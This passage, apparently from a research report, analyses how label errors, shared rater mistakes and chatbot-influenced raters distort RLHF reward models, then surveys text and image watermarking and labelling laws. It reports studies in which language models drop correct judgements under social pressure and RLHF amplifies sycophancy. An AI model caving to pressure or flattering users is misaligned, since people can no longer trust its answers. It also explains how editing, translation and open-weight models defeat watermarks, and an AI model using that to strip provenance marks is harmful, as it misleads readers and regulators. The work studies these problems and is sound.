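The equation for taste also includes only one influence, the model's output. People also talk to friends, read old books and disagree with their colleagues. If these other influences pull taste back towards its starting point as strongly as the model's output pulls it away, taste settles halfway between the starting point and the output. If they pull three times as strongly, taste moves only a quarter of the way towards the output. Both cases make lock-in harder but don't rule it out. The equation also assumes that people like what they see often. If they tire of it, as readers may tire of a chatbot's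 stock phrases, exposure lowers the winner's score and helps its rivals.

A developer could directly measure how chatbot use changes people's preferences by asking them to judge a fixed set of answer pairs, randomly assigning some of them to use a chatbot heavily for several months, and then repeating the test. Comparing this year's raters with last year's would be cheaper, but any difference might instead come from changes in who the raters are or what instructions they were given.

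Even a large drift in raters' preferences would not always be an error. When raters represent the public, one of Coyne's three roles, they should reflect its new tastes. But the developer's own product may have produced those tastes. Raters' approval is then weaker evidence that the developer's original choice was good, since a different model might have received similar approval after similar exposure. Most people in the writing experiments did not notice the slant that shifted their views, which is a reason to give such a shift less weight than a change of mind that people can explain.

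## What wrong or distorted labels do to a reward model

Research on label errors rarely distinguishes between a rater who copied a chatbot, one misled by a polluted search result and one whose attention lapsed. The studies below either add errors to a dataset or look for existing ones. None measures how many errors come from synthetic media, but they show how much harm a given amount and pattern of error can do.

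### Errors that strike at random

Suppose raters who made no mistakes would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a fraction e of their labels then flips at random. The dataset will show A winning at a rate of

recorded rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

Suppose A is truly better than B in a share p of comparisons, and a share e of the labels are flipped at random. The recorded win rate for A is then p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. The first term counts A's wins that are recorded correctly, and the second counts B's wins that are recorded as wins for A. If p is 80% and e is 20%, the recorded rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this model of error.

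Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the scores of answers A and B equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that A is preferred. When p in the labels falls from 0.80 to 0.68, the gap that a reward model learns falls from ln(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39, to ln(0.68 / 0.32), or 0.75, though A still scores higher than B.

| True preference for A | Score gap without errors | Recorded preference | Score gap learned |
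|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

*The effect of flipping 20% of labels at random.*

If fewer than half the labels are flipped at random, every win rate moves towards 50% but not past it, so the ranking of answers doesn't change. Strong preferences shrink the most. When one label in five is flipped, even an answer that raters always prefer wins only 80% of its recorded comparisons.

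When the gaps are smaller, RLHF's penalty holds the model closer to its starting point. A developer could weaken the penalty to compensate, but no single adjustment would restore both the strong and the weak preferences. Random errors also make the data less informative. Chowdhury and colleagues show that a developer who corrects for the errors needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as much data to do equally well, where e is the fraction of labels flipped. That is 2.8 times as much data when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 times when 40% are.

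*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly gradual decline in practice. Replacing half the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84.3% to 75.7%. An arbitrary choice between two answers is right half the time, so this is roughly like flipping a quarter of the labels.

### Corrupting a reward model step by step

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the decline in more detail. Wu took the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained two reward models on each version. One used DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and the other used Gemma 2 (2 billion). Each model then scored 8,552 comparisons that Wu had left unchanged.

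Swapping 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Reward models are usually tested by how often they score the preferred answer higher, and that rate barely changed at first.

| Labels swapped | Fall in DeBERTa's accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

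The flip formula explains why the two measures differ. Random errors narrow the gaps between scores without reversing them, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher. But the formula doesn't predict the exact sizes of the gaps. At a flip rate of 32.6%, at most 35% of any gap should remain, yet Gemma kept half. Gemma was trained on each comparison only once, so perhaps it never learned the full gap even from the unaltered labels.

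In Wu's experiment, swapping labels changed the order of the answers as well as shrinking the gap between their scores. The smaller gap alone would not necessarily mean a worse ranking, since halving every score would leave the order unchanged. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked answers differently from the version trained on the original labels in 11% of comparisons, and with 30% swapped, in 20%. Some of this difference would probably occur between any two training runs. DeBERTa also came to rely more on length, with the correlation between an answer's length and its score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

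It also matters which labels are wrong. In a further test, Wu swapped 30% of labels, choosing either the clearest comparisons or the closest ones. Swapping the clearest left the signal largely intact, but swapping the closest nearly destroyed it in both models. Wu attributes this to close comparisons contributing disproportionately to what a reward model learns. Raters are also most likely to guess or ask a chatbot when a comparison is close.

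Wu then tested whether corrupted reward models still pick good answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, a corrupted reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the uncorrupted reward model graded the pick. With half the labels swapped, picking the best of many answers gained nothing over picking one at random. Yet the corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would see what looked like steady progress. Even random scores would show this rise, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of eight.

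The 50% condition is extreme because it leaves no information in the labels. Wu also didn't run full RLHF, and commercial reward models are usually larger than the two in the experiment. If the difference between DeBERTa and Gemma reflects a trend, larger models may tolerate more random error.

### Errors that raters share

Majority voting removes independent errors much better than shared ones. Two groups of raters could each have an individual error rate of 20% for different reasons. In the first group, all the mistakes are independent. In the second, one comparison in ten depends on a widely repeated falsehood that every rater believes, so they all choose the wrong answer. On the remaining comparisons, each rater is independently wrong one time in nine, which brings the individual error rate to 10% + 90% × 1/9, or 20%.

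| Number of raters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Adding raters can't bring the second group's error rate below 10%, and filtering for agreement raises it. If the developer keeps only the comparisons on which all five raters agree, about 0.1% of the remaining labels are wrong when errors are independent. With the shared falsehood, 17% are wrong, up from 11% before filtering. The filter removes many comparisons that the majority labeled correctly but keeps every one on which the falsehood misled all five raters.

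Raters who consult chatbots may make the same errors too, even if they use different chatbots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts it. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority choice counted as correct. On the main dataset, nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The actual panel reached 72.0%, and the best single model 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

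Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, then

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. More judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent performance, even when given the right answers.

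Newer models are more accurate but still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons from RewardBench. The three models come from different companies, and each chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time. But they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model alone. Adding weaker models brought in more independent errors but slightly lowered the majority's accuracy.

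Shared errors can also reverse a ranking that random errors would leave intact. Suppose 60% of raters would prefer a correct answer to a familiar false one, but 30% of those raters choose the false answer because they have come to believe a falsehood in circulation. The correct answer's share drops to 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, and the reward model learns to score the false answer higher. This changes only 18% of all the labels, and if the same number had flipped at random, the correct answer would still have won 56% of the time.

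A one-sided error of this kind grows during RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses raters who lean towards answers that agree with the user. The effect depends on how they judge pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If raters lean towards agreement in those pairs, the reward model learns to favour it, and tuning can then make agreement more common than in the starting model.

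### Choices that raters fail to recognise

Developers might ask raters to explain their labels in order to catch bad ones. Wu tested whether people would notice that a choice was not their own. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the selected answer and asked why they had chosen it. For each person, four of these pages showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

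Participants objected to only 18 of these 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged. Thirty-nine of the 50 people objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it for its accuracy.

The written justifications suggest that not everyone was deceived. Language models sorted them by content, with some further checks. 71 were too vague to classify, 42 drew on the substituted answer, and 69 drew on the answer the person had really chosen. The people who wrote those 69 apparently remembered something of their choice, and either hadn't read the new page closely or didn't want to object.

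The result shows that a plausible justification is poor evidence that a rater made the choice. If people can defend an answer they rejected moments earlier, a rater who copied a chatbot's choice could probably defend that too. The result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are unreliable, because the original choices may have been well founded.

The experiment also provides evidence about the quality of ordinary labels. Participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If every pair had a truly better answer, and the participants and the original raters made errors independently and at the same rate, each group would have been wrong about 33% of the time. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste, so the real error rate is probably lower.

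Wu also tried a similar trick on 15 language models. After each model had chosen an answer, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. The models could see their earlier reply, which included their reasons. When that reply included only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false claim.

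Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told the models what they had chosen, but added that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Across the 13 models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. If a rater reveals which answer they favour when asking a chatbot for a second opinion, the chatbot may simply agree.

### Answers that express no preference

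Some labels may not record a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of a "non-attitude" from survey research, where people often answer questions they have no opinion on. They looked for people who had rated the same or very similar content more than once in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms.

In PRISM, the same person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 cases (20%). One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful requests were. One gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, but 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons between requests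 that the researchers judged equivalent.

Researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, because the content gave people little to have a preference about. In another 14, people seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced or evasive, and one person rated it 87 and then 54. Because all 44 cases were inconsistent, these proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

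The flip formula would cover people without a preference if they chose at random, but the inconsistency in PluriHarms was biased in one direction. The less consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

It is unclear whether the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything at 100 is consistent, so selecting for consistency may favour severe raters as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Both datasets also use numerical ratings, and people may be more consistent when choosing between two answers.

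### Raters' working conditions

Raters who work in the same conditions may also make the same errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend long periods with distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the rate at which they choose the comforting answer by δ, the rate across all labels rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, it rises by 3 points.

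Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift, even if they work independently, because strain pushes them all in the same direction. A rise from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the score gap. In the ideal version of RLHF with a penalty of 0.1, that increase multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12 / 0.1), or about 3.3.

Shared conditions also make such a shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and choices within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The calculation is the same as for Kohli's panel of models.

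Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to look for the effect. An auditor with a company's records could check whether raters' choices change with session length, how much distressing material they have recently seen or a change in their instructions. Outsiders without those records could give models 200 prompts, some about trauma or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how quickly and strongly the answers validate the user's feelings. The planned pilot would run this second test on three versions of Tülu 3, but it couldn't show whether raters' working conditions caused any difference.

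No rater data supports this proposal yet, and the values of f and δ are only illustrations. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing model answers. Besides helping researchers study strain, the records could show whether raters' choices shift when a popular chatbot is released or updated, although researchers would have to rule out other changes at the same time. Comparing a reward model with held-back labels from the same raters wouldn't reveal a shared shift, because those labels would contain it too.

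### Training that corrects for errors

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, training can allow for it. Reversing the flip formula recovers the true preference:

p = (recorded rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the earlier example, (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.60 gives back 0.80. Chowdhury and colleagues build the same correction into training. A model's loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and here it is high when the model considers the recorded choice unlikely. They replace it with

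corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded choice − e × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2e)

When e is 20%, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded choice minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite choice. The correction may be wrong for any single label, but on average the effect of the flipped labels cancels out, leaving the loss that error-free labels would have given.

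Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training a small model to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the preference labels. A separate classifier scored the results, with 1 as roughly the best possible score. RLHF scored 0.99 with clean labels, 0.78 with flipped labels and 0.94 with flipped labels and the correction. The researchers flipped the labels themselves, so they knew the error rate.

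A developer usually has to estimate the error rate, and a poor estimate distorts the result. If the true rate is 20% but the developer assumes 30%, the formula turns a recorded 68% into 95% instead of 80%. If the developer assumes 10%, it gives 72.5%.

Estimates for real datasets vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP. These flags are not confirmed errors, and the HH-RLHF figure seems too high to be a rate of random errors. If 39% of its choices were random errors, nobody could predict more than 61% of the recorded choices, yet Sharma and colleagues' statistical model predicted 71.3% of those in their sample.

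The method also assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong, which the evidence on close calls and shared falsehoods makes implausible. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair, but the labels alone are generally not enough to determine that rate. If 68% of the recorded labels favor one response, the true preference could be 80% with one label in five flipped, or 68% with no errors.

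*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, uses a small set of trusted labels to help estimate two error rates for each answer: the chance that raters mark it bad when it is good, and the chance that they mark it good when it is bad. The method adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels resemble the trusted ones for similar answers, then uses the estimates to correct the loss.

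The team tested this on three datasets. They treated the existing labels as correct, set aside 5% as the trusted set, and added errors to the rest at rates that varied from answer to answer. They measured the results with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Training method on the HelpSteer dataset | R² |
|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 |
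| One error rate for all labels | 0.10 |
| A separate estimate for each answer | 0.34 |

Separate estimates clearly help, although the best result is still far from perfect. The method works with ratings of single answers but doesn't yet cover comparisons between two. It also requires the two error rates for any answer to add up to less than 100%, because otherwise the labels are uninformative or misleading. Raters can fail that condition on hard material. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading conditions, reversing every verdict would have been more accurate than accepting it.

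When errors come from synthetic media, the correction depends heavily on who labels the trusted set. If those people read the same false pages as the other raters, or consult the same chatbot, their labels will contain the same mistakes, and the correction will treat those mistakes as true. Supervised experts who check original sources would be safer, but they cost more, and they would need to judge about 8,000 comparisons to label 5% of a dataset the size of HH-RLHF.

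## Marking generated content when it is made

Even an expert labelling a trusted set can't always tell from a finished text whether a model wrote it. But the company that runs the model knows this when the model produces the text, and can mark the content by hiding a watermark in it or by adding signed metadata, a record that travels with the file.

### A watermark in the choice of words

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes how to leave a signal in these draws. Before each draw, the software feeds the preceding token and a secret key into a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a favoured part and the rest. The same key and preceding token always produce the same split. The software then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every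 favoured token, and the model draws as usual.

Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight in the draw by e^δ. If δ is 2, the factor is about 7.4. When two words are equally suitable and only one is favoured, the model picks the favoured one 88% of the time instead of 50%. But if the context gives an unfavoured word a starting probability of 99.9%, the model still picks it 99.3% of the time. Quotations, standard phrases and much computer code therefore carry very little of the signal.

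Someone with the key can detect the watermark without running the model. A program recreates the split at every position and counts the favoured tokens. If the text has T tokens, G of them favoured, and the favoured part makes up a share γ of the vocabulary, then

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The formula divides the excess over what chance would give by the typical size of a chance deviation. Suppose the split is even and 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, where chance would give 100. Then z is 30 / √50, or 4.2. With a threshold of 4, the test wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. In principle, that is a far lower error rate than that of detectors that don't rely on a mark, which wrongly flag around 1% of old web pages.

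### SynthID-Text

Google's SynthID-Text changes how the software draws words from the model's scores, but not the scores themselves. Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content* describes the method as a tournament between candidate words. In the simplest version, the software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities and uses the key and the preceding words to assign each a value of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher value wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The full version has more candidates and several rounds.

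If the two candidates are different words, the winner has the value 1 three times out of four, because both must have drawn a 0 for it to lose out. If they are the same word, the chance is one in two. So if c is the chance of drawing the same word twice,

average value of the winner = 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − c)

The average is 0.70 for an open choice with c = 0.2, well above the 0.50 expected in unmarked text, but only 0.525 for a predictable word with c = 0.9. Like the favoured-word scheme, SynthID-Text therefore leaves a weaker signal when words are predictable.

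This method can preserve how often the model uses each word, averaged over all possible keys. A word with probability p is chosen if it fills both places, or if it fills one and wins the match, which happens half the time. Its chance of appearing is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.5, which equals p. Scimex's *Can we 'watermark' AI-generated text so we know where it came from?* reports that the tool also has a "distortionary" mode, which makes the watermark easier to detect but slightly reduces quality.

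Google tested the quality-preserving mode on users of its chatbot, Gemini. It randomly sent their prompts to a version with or without the watermark and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses. Google found no sign in the ratings that the watermark had made the answers worse. Such ratings are a crude measure of quality, as the GPT-4o episode showed, but random assignment makes this a fair comparison of what users noticed. The trial did not measure how often the watermark could still be detected after people edited the text and posted it online.

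### Short, edited and translated text

A detector can distinguish a watermark from chance only if the text is long enough. If 65% of tokens are favoured, as in the worked example, z is 0.3 × √T for a text of T tokens, so it reaches the threshold of 4 at about 178 tokens.

Editing weakens the signal by more than the share of words changed. Each split depends on the preceding token, so replacing one token spoils both its own check and the next token's. If an editor replaces one token in five at random, only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the checks survive.

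| Length in tokens | z, unedited | z, one token in five replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 6.1 |

*Expected results for a text in which 65% of tokens were favoured when the model wrote it.*

This kind of watermark can survive moderate editing in a long article, but probably not in a product review. Translation replaces every token, so it removes the watermark completely. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet".

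The output of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is harder to mark. Both methods work in the software that draws the tokens, so a person who runs the model on their own computer can avoid them by using different software. Developers can try to build a watermark into the parameters, but later training may weaken it.

Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company's watermark exists. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) applies a test in which a model must choose a word from a fixed set to follow a sentence, and the tester varies the earlier and later parts of that sentence separately. A watermark that depends on the last few tokens should push the choice in the same direction whenever those tokens recur, whatever came before them. But a model may favor a certain word after a certain phrase even without a watermark, and the test can't distinguish the two cases.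 The test also fails when one word is already nearly certain to be chosen, because a watermark then has little effect on the choice.

### Signed records for files

Images, audio, video and PDFs can carry metadata. The main standard for signing it comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The standard's record is called a manifest.

When an image generator makes a picture, it writes a manifest stating that a generative model produced the picture. It computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if the data change at all. It then signs the hash and the statements with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer. If someone crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that records the crop and refers to the earlier manifest. The new manifest contains a hash of the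 cropped picture and has its own signature.

To verify the result, a viewer's software recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the signatures and looks up the certificates in a list of trusted signers. If everything matches, the viewer knows who vouched for each step and that nobody has altered the file since the last signature, but not whether the statements are true. For example, a person can photograph a generated picture on a screen with a camera that signs its files, and the signature will be valid.

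The record is often lost because many platforms drop the metadata when they re-encode uploaded images, and a screenshot is a new file with no history. A viewer can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing manifest. A watermark in the pixels can survive a screenshot but holds much less information, so companies increasingly use both manifests and watermarks. Google's SynthID partners include OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

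Plain text has no comparable place for a signed record. When someone copies a chatbot's answer into a web page, they copy only the words, so the only mark that can go with the answer is a watermark in the words themselves.

### A trace in the next model

A watermark can also show up in a model trained on the marked text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) describes a case in which Alice runs a watermarked model and Bob fine-tunes his own on its answers. The watermark makes certain words slightly more frequent in those answers, Bob's model learns the pattern, and Alice can use her key to test for it in his model's output.

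The researchers found the trace in models they had fine-tuned on watermarked instructions and answers. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, a longer 2025 work that includes the study as a chapter, reports detection with a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A model that had never seen the marked text would show a trace this strong less than once in 100,000 tests. Without a watermark, it was difficult to detect that a model had been trained on the text in the most realistic settings.

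A simplified calculation shows why such a small share is enough. Suppose a model faces many choices between two equally good words, and the marking favours one of them. Marked text uses the favoured word 88% of the time and other text uses it 50% of the time. If 5% of the training text is marked, the favoured word appears 51.9% of the time overall. Nobody could see this difference in a single answer, but if the new model copied the frequencies exactly, about 11,000 such choices would raise z above 4.

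These results come from fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the test would work on a model pretrained on trillions of tokens, with text from several companies that use different keys. The trace also appears only after training, so the test can't help a developer clean a corpus beforehand, and it doesn't measure whether the training text made the model worse. It could help reveal that annotators secretly used chatbots. A developer that tuned a model on supposedly human demonstrations could ask a chatbot company to test the model for its watermark. A positive result would show that something was wrong with the demonstrations, even if each was too short to test alone.

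### Article 50 and its code of practice

The strongest push for watermarks on text comes from the European Union. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires companies that provide generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation (EUR-Lex) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, so it now covers them too. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

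A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in June 2026, describes how to comply. Under the code, most content needs both signed metadata and a watermark. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, points out that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata, although the code doesn't name it. Text that can't carry metadata needs only a watermark, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the code exempts text under 200 tokens. The worked example suggests that detection becomes reliable at about that length.

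The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI or DeepSeek. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the law and show that its own methods are adequate.

Several gaps in these rules matter for training data. Article 50 applies to finished AI systems, and the code only encourages companies that release a model on its own to build in a mark. The code's first draft would have made this a firm commitment for signatories, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Content already circulating before 2 August 2026 needs no mark, according to the law firm Cobalt, though the Commission recommends adding one where feasible. Nearly four years of chatbot text from before that date can therefore stay on the web unmarked.

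Paul Weiss, another law firm, explains that the law also exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. Companies may mark such text anyway. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, reports that the watermark from Anthropic's chatbot Claude also appears in text that Claude only proofread. A developer who discarded every marked page would lose some essays that people wrote themselves.

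### China and California

China's rules emphasize visible labels more. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other agencies, took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of generated content, including text. They also require a hidden label in each file's metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a reference number. They encourage watermarks but don't require them.

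The Chinese rules also require platforms to check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell users the result, which the European rules mostly leave voluntary. If a platform finds the label, it tells users that the content is generated. If it finds no label but the uploader declares the content as generated, it says that the content may be generated. If it detects only other signs, it marks the content as suspected. These grades are useful because they show users whether the platform is relying on a record or a guess. A user can ask the provider for a version without the visible label but must add one before publishing. The provider must keep a log for at least six months.

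California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio those systems make, and to offer a free tool that detects it. The act doesn't cover text. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The amendment also requires large platforms to detect provenance data and show it to users from 2027, and forbids them to knowingly remove it.

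| Jurisdiction | Generated text | Images, audio and video |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Machine-readable mark; under the code, a watermark from 200 tokens | Machine-readable mark; under the code, usually signed metadata and a watermark |
| China | Visible label in many cases; hidden label in files | Visible label in many cases; hidden label in files |
| California | Not covered | Hidden disclosure; visible one if the user wants it |

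Any crawler can search for a visible label, which is not true of a secret watermark. But someone can remove the label by deleting one line, even where doing so is illegal.

### Who marks text now

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that Anthropic began watermarking Claude's output worldwide in August 2026. OpenAI's plan is narrower. According to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, the company will mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and businesses that use its models through the programming interface can opt in. OpenAI's tests showed that editing the text can weaken the mark.

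Under OpenAI's plan, an American marketing firm that writes articles with ChatGPT would publish them without a watermark, and so would a content farm that uses the API and doesn't opt in to watermarking. Those are plausible sources of much of the generated English text that crawlers collect. A law that applies to systems used in Europe will lead companies to mark that text only if they find it simpler to have one policy worldwide.

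### Marks in a web crawl

A text watermark survives scraping better than any other mark because extraction software keeps the words. The software usually throws away page layout and metadata, and it may remove a visible label along with the menus and footers. Image datasets can lose marks too, because developers often resize pictures and save them as new files, which drops a C2PA manifest unless they deliberately keep it.

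Watermarks are harder to detect on pages that mix generated and human text. Suppose a page has 1,000 tokens, of which a chatbot wrote 200 and people wrote the rest. The 200 tokens would give a z of 4.2 if tested alone, but the whole page gives only 30 / √250, or 1.9. A developer can test each passage separately, but this requires many more tests and so produces more false alarms.

False alarms are otherwise a small worry. At a false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000, testing a billion unmarked pages would wrongly flag 30,000. Testing for ten companies' watermarks would raise this to about 300,000, or 0.03% of the pages.

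The more serious obstacle is access to the keys. Each company's detector recognises only that company's watermark, and IPTC notes that anyone checking content must currently try one system after another. The code requires signatories to offer free detection, and to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can do this with a standard way to pass on queries, a readable label in the content naming the detector to use, a shared detector, or something comparable.

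Even so, the arrangement suits a journalist checking one suspicious article better than a developer screening a web crawl. Freshfields reports that the code guarantees free access without limits on volume to regulators, the media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, among others, but AI developers aren't on that list. Sending two billion pages to five companies' detectors at a total of 1,000 queries a second would take about 116 days. Running the detectors locally would be much faster, but the companies would have to hand out their keys, which would make their watermarks easier to remove or forge. A shared detector that companies trust with their keys might be the best compromise, though somebody would have to pay for screening at that scale.

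Incomplete coverage limits what filtering can achieve. Suppose a third of the pages in a crawl are generated, 60% of those came from a service that adds watermarks, and 70% of the watermarks are still detectable. The developer can then find and remove 42% of the generated pages, which lowers the generated share of the crawl from 33% to about 22%. Short texts, heavily edited texts and output from open-weight models would be overrepresented among the generated pages that remain.

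It isn't obvious that the developer should remove the marked pages, because it couldn't use a watermark to tell rephrased web text, which can help training, from generated textbooks, which often hurt it. It might be better to record which pages are marked and compare models trained with and without them. Marks could also help preserve a stock of human text, but an unmarked page isn't necessarily human, so a reliable date from before ChatGPT is more useful for that purpose than the absence of a watermark.

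Watermarks would be even less effective at detecting annotators' use of AI. The summaries that crowdworkers copied from ChatGPT in 2023 were about 100 words long, or very roughly 130 tokens. That is below the code's threshold, and at the strength in the worked example, z would average only 3.4. A developer could get a stronger signal by pooling all the text from one worker, but ratings contain no text to test.

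### How labels change what readers believe

Raters who look up a claim can't see a watermark. Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a provider can fully comply with Article 50(2) while the person who receives the content learns nothing from the mark. European law also requires visible labels in some cases, such as deepfakes and generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but such text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A search engine or a rating platform could show raters the result of a watermark check, and experiments with labelled news give some idea of how raters would react.

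Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Readers judged headlines less accurate and were less willing to share them when they were labelled as AI-generated. This happened whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or a model had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Readers seem to have assumed that AI had written the whole article without human help, which suggests that a label saying what the AI did would cause less needless doubt.

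A label that lowers a rater's belief in true and false claims alike does not help the rater tell them apart, and neither does an online search that raises belief in both.

Labels can also fail to make generated content less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans a generated argument for a policy. The arguments shifted opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI had written the argument made no significant difference, although almost all of them believed the label. Perhaps people discount a labeled headline because they have little besides the label to judge it by, but judge an argument by its content.

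Labelling only some content creates a separate risk, because people may trust the unlabelled content more. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines but not others. People rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than did a control group that saw no warnings. They apparently took the missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the headline. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect went away, probably because a headline with no mark then looked unchecked.

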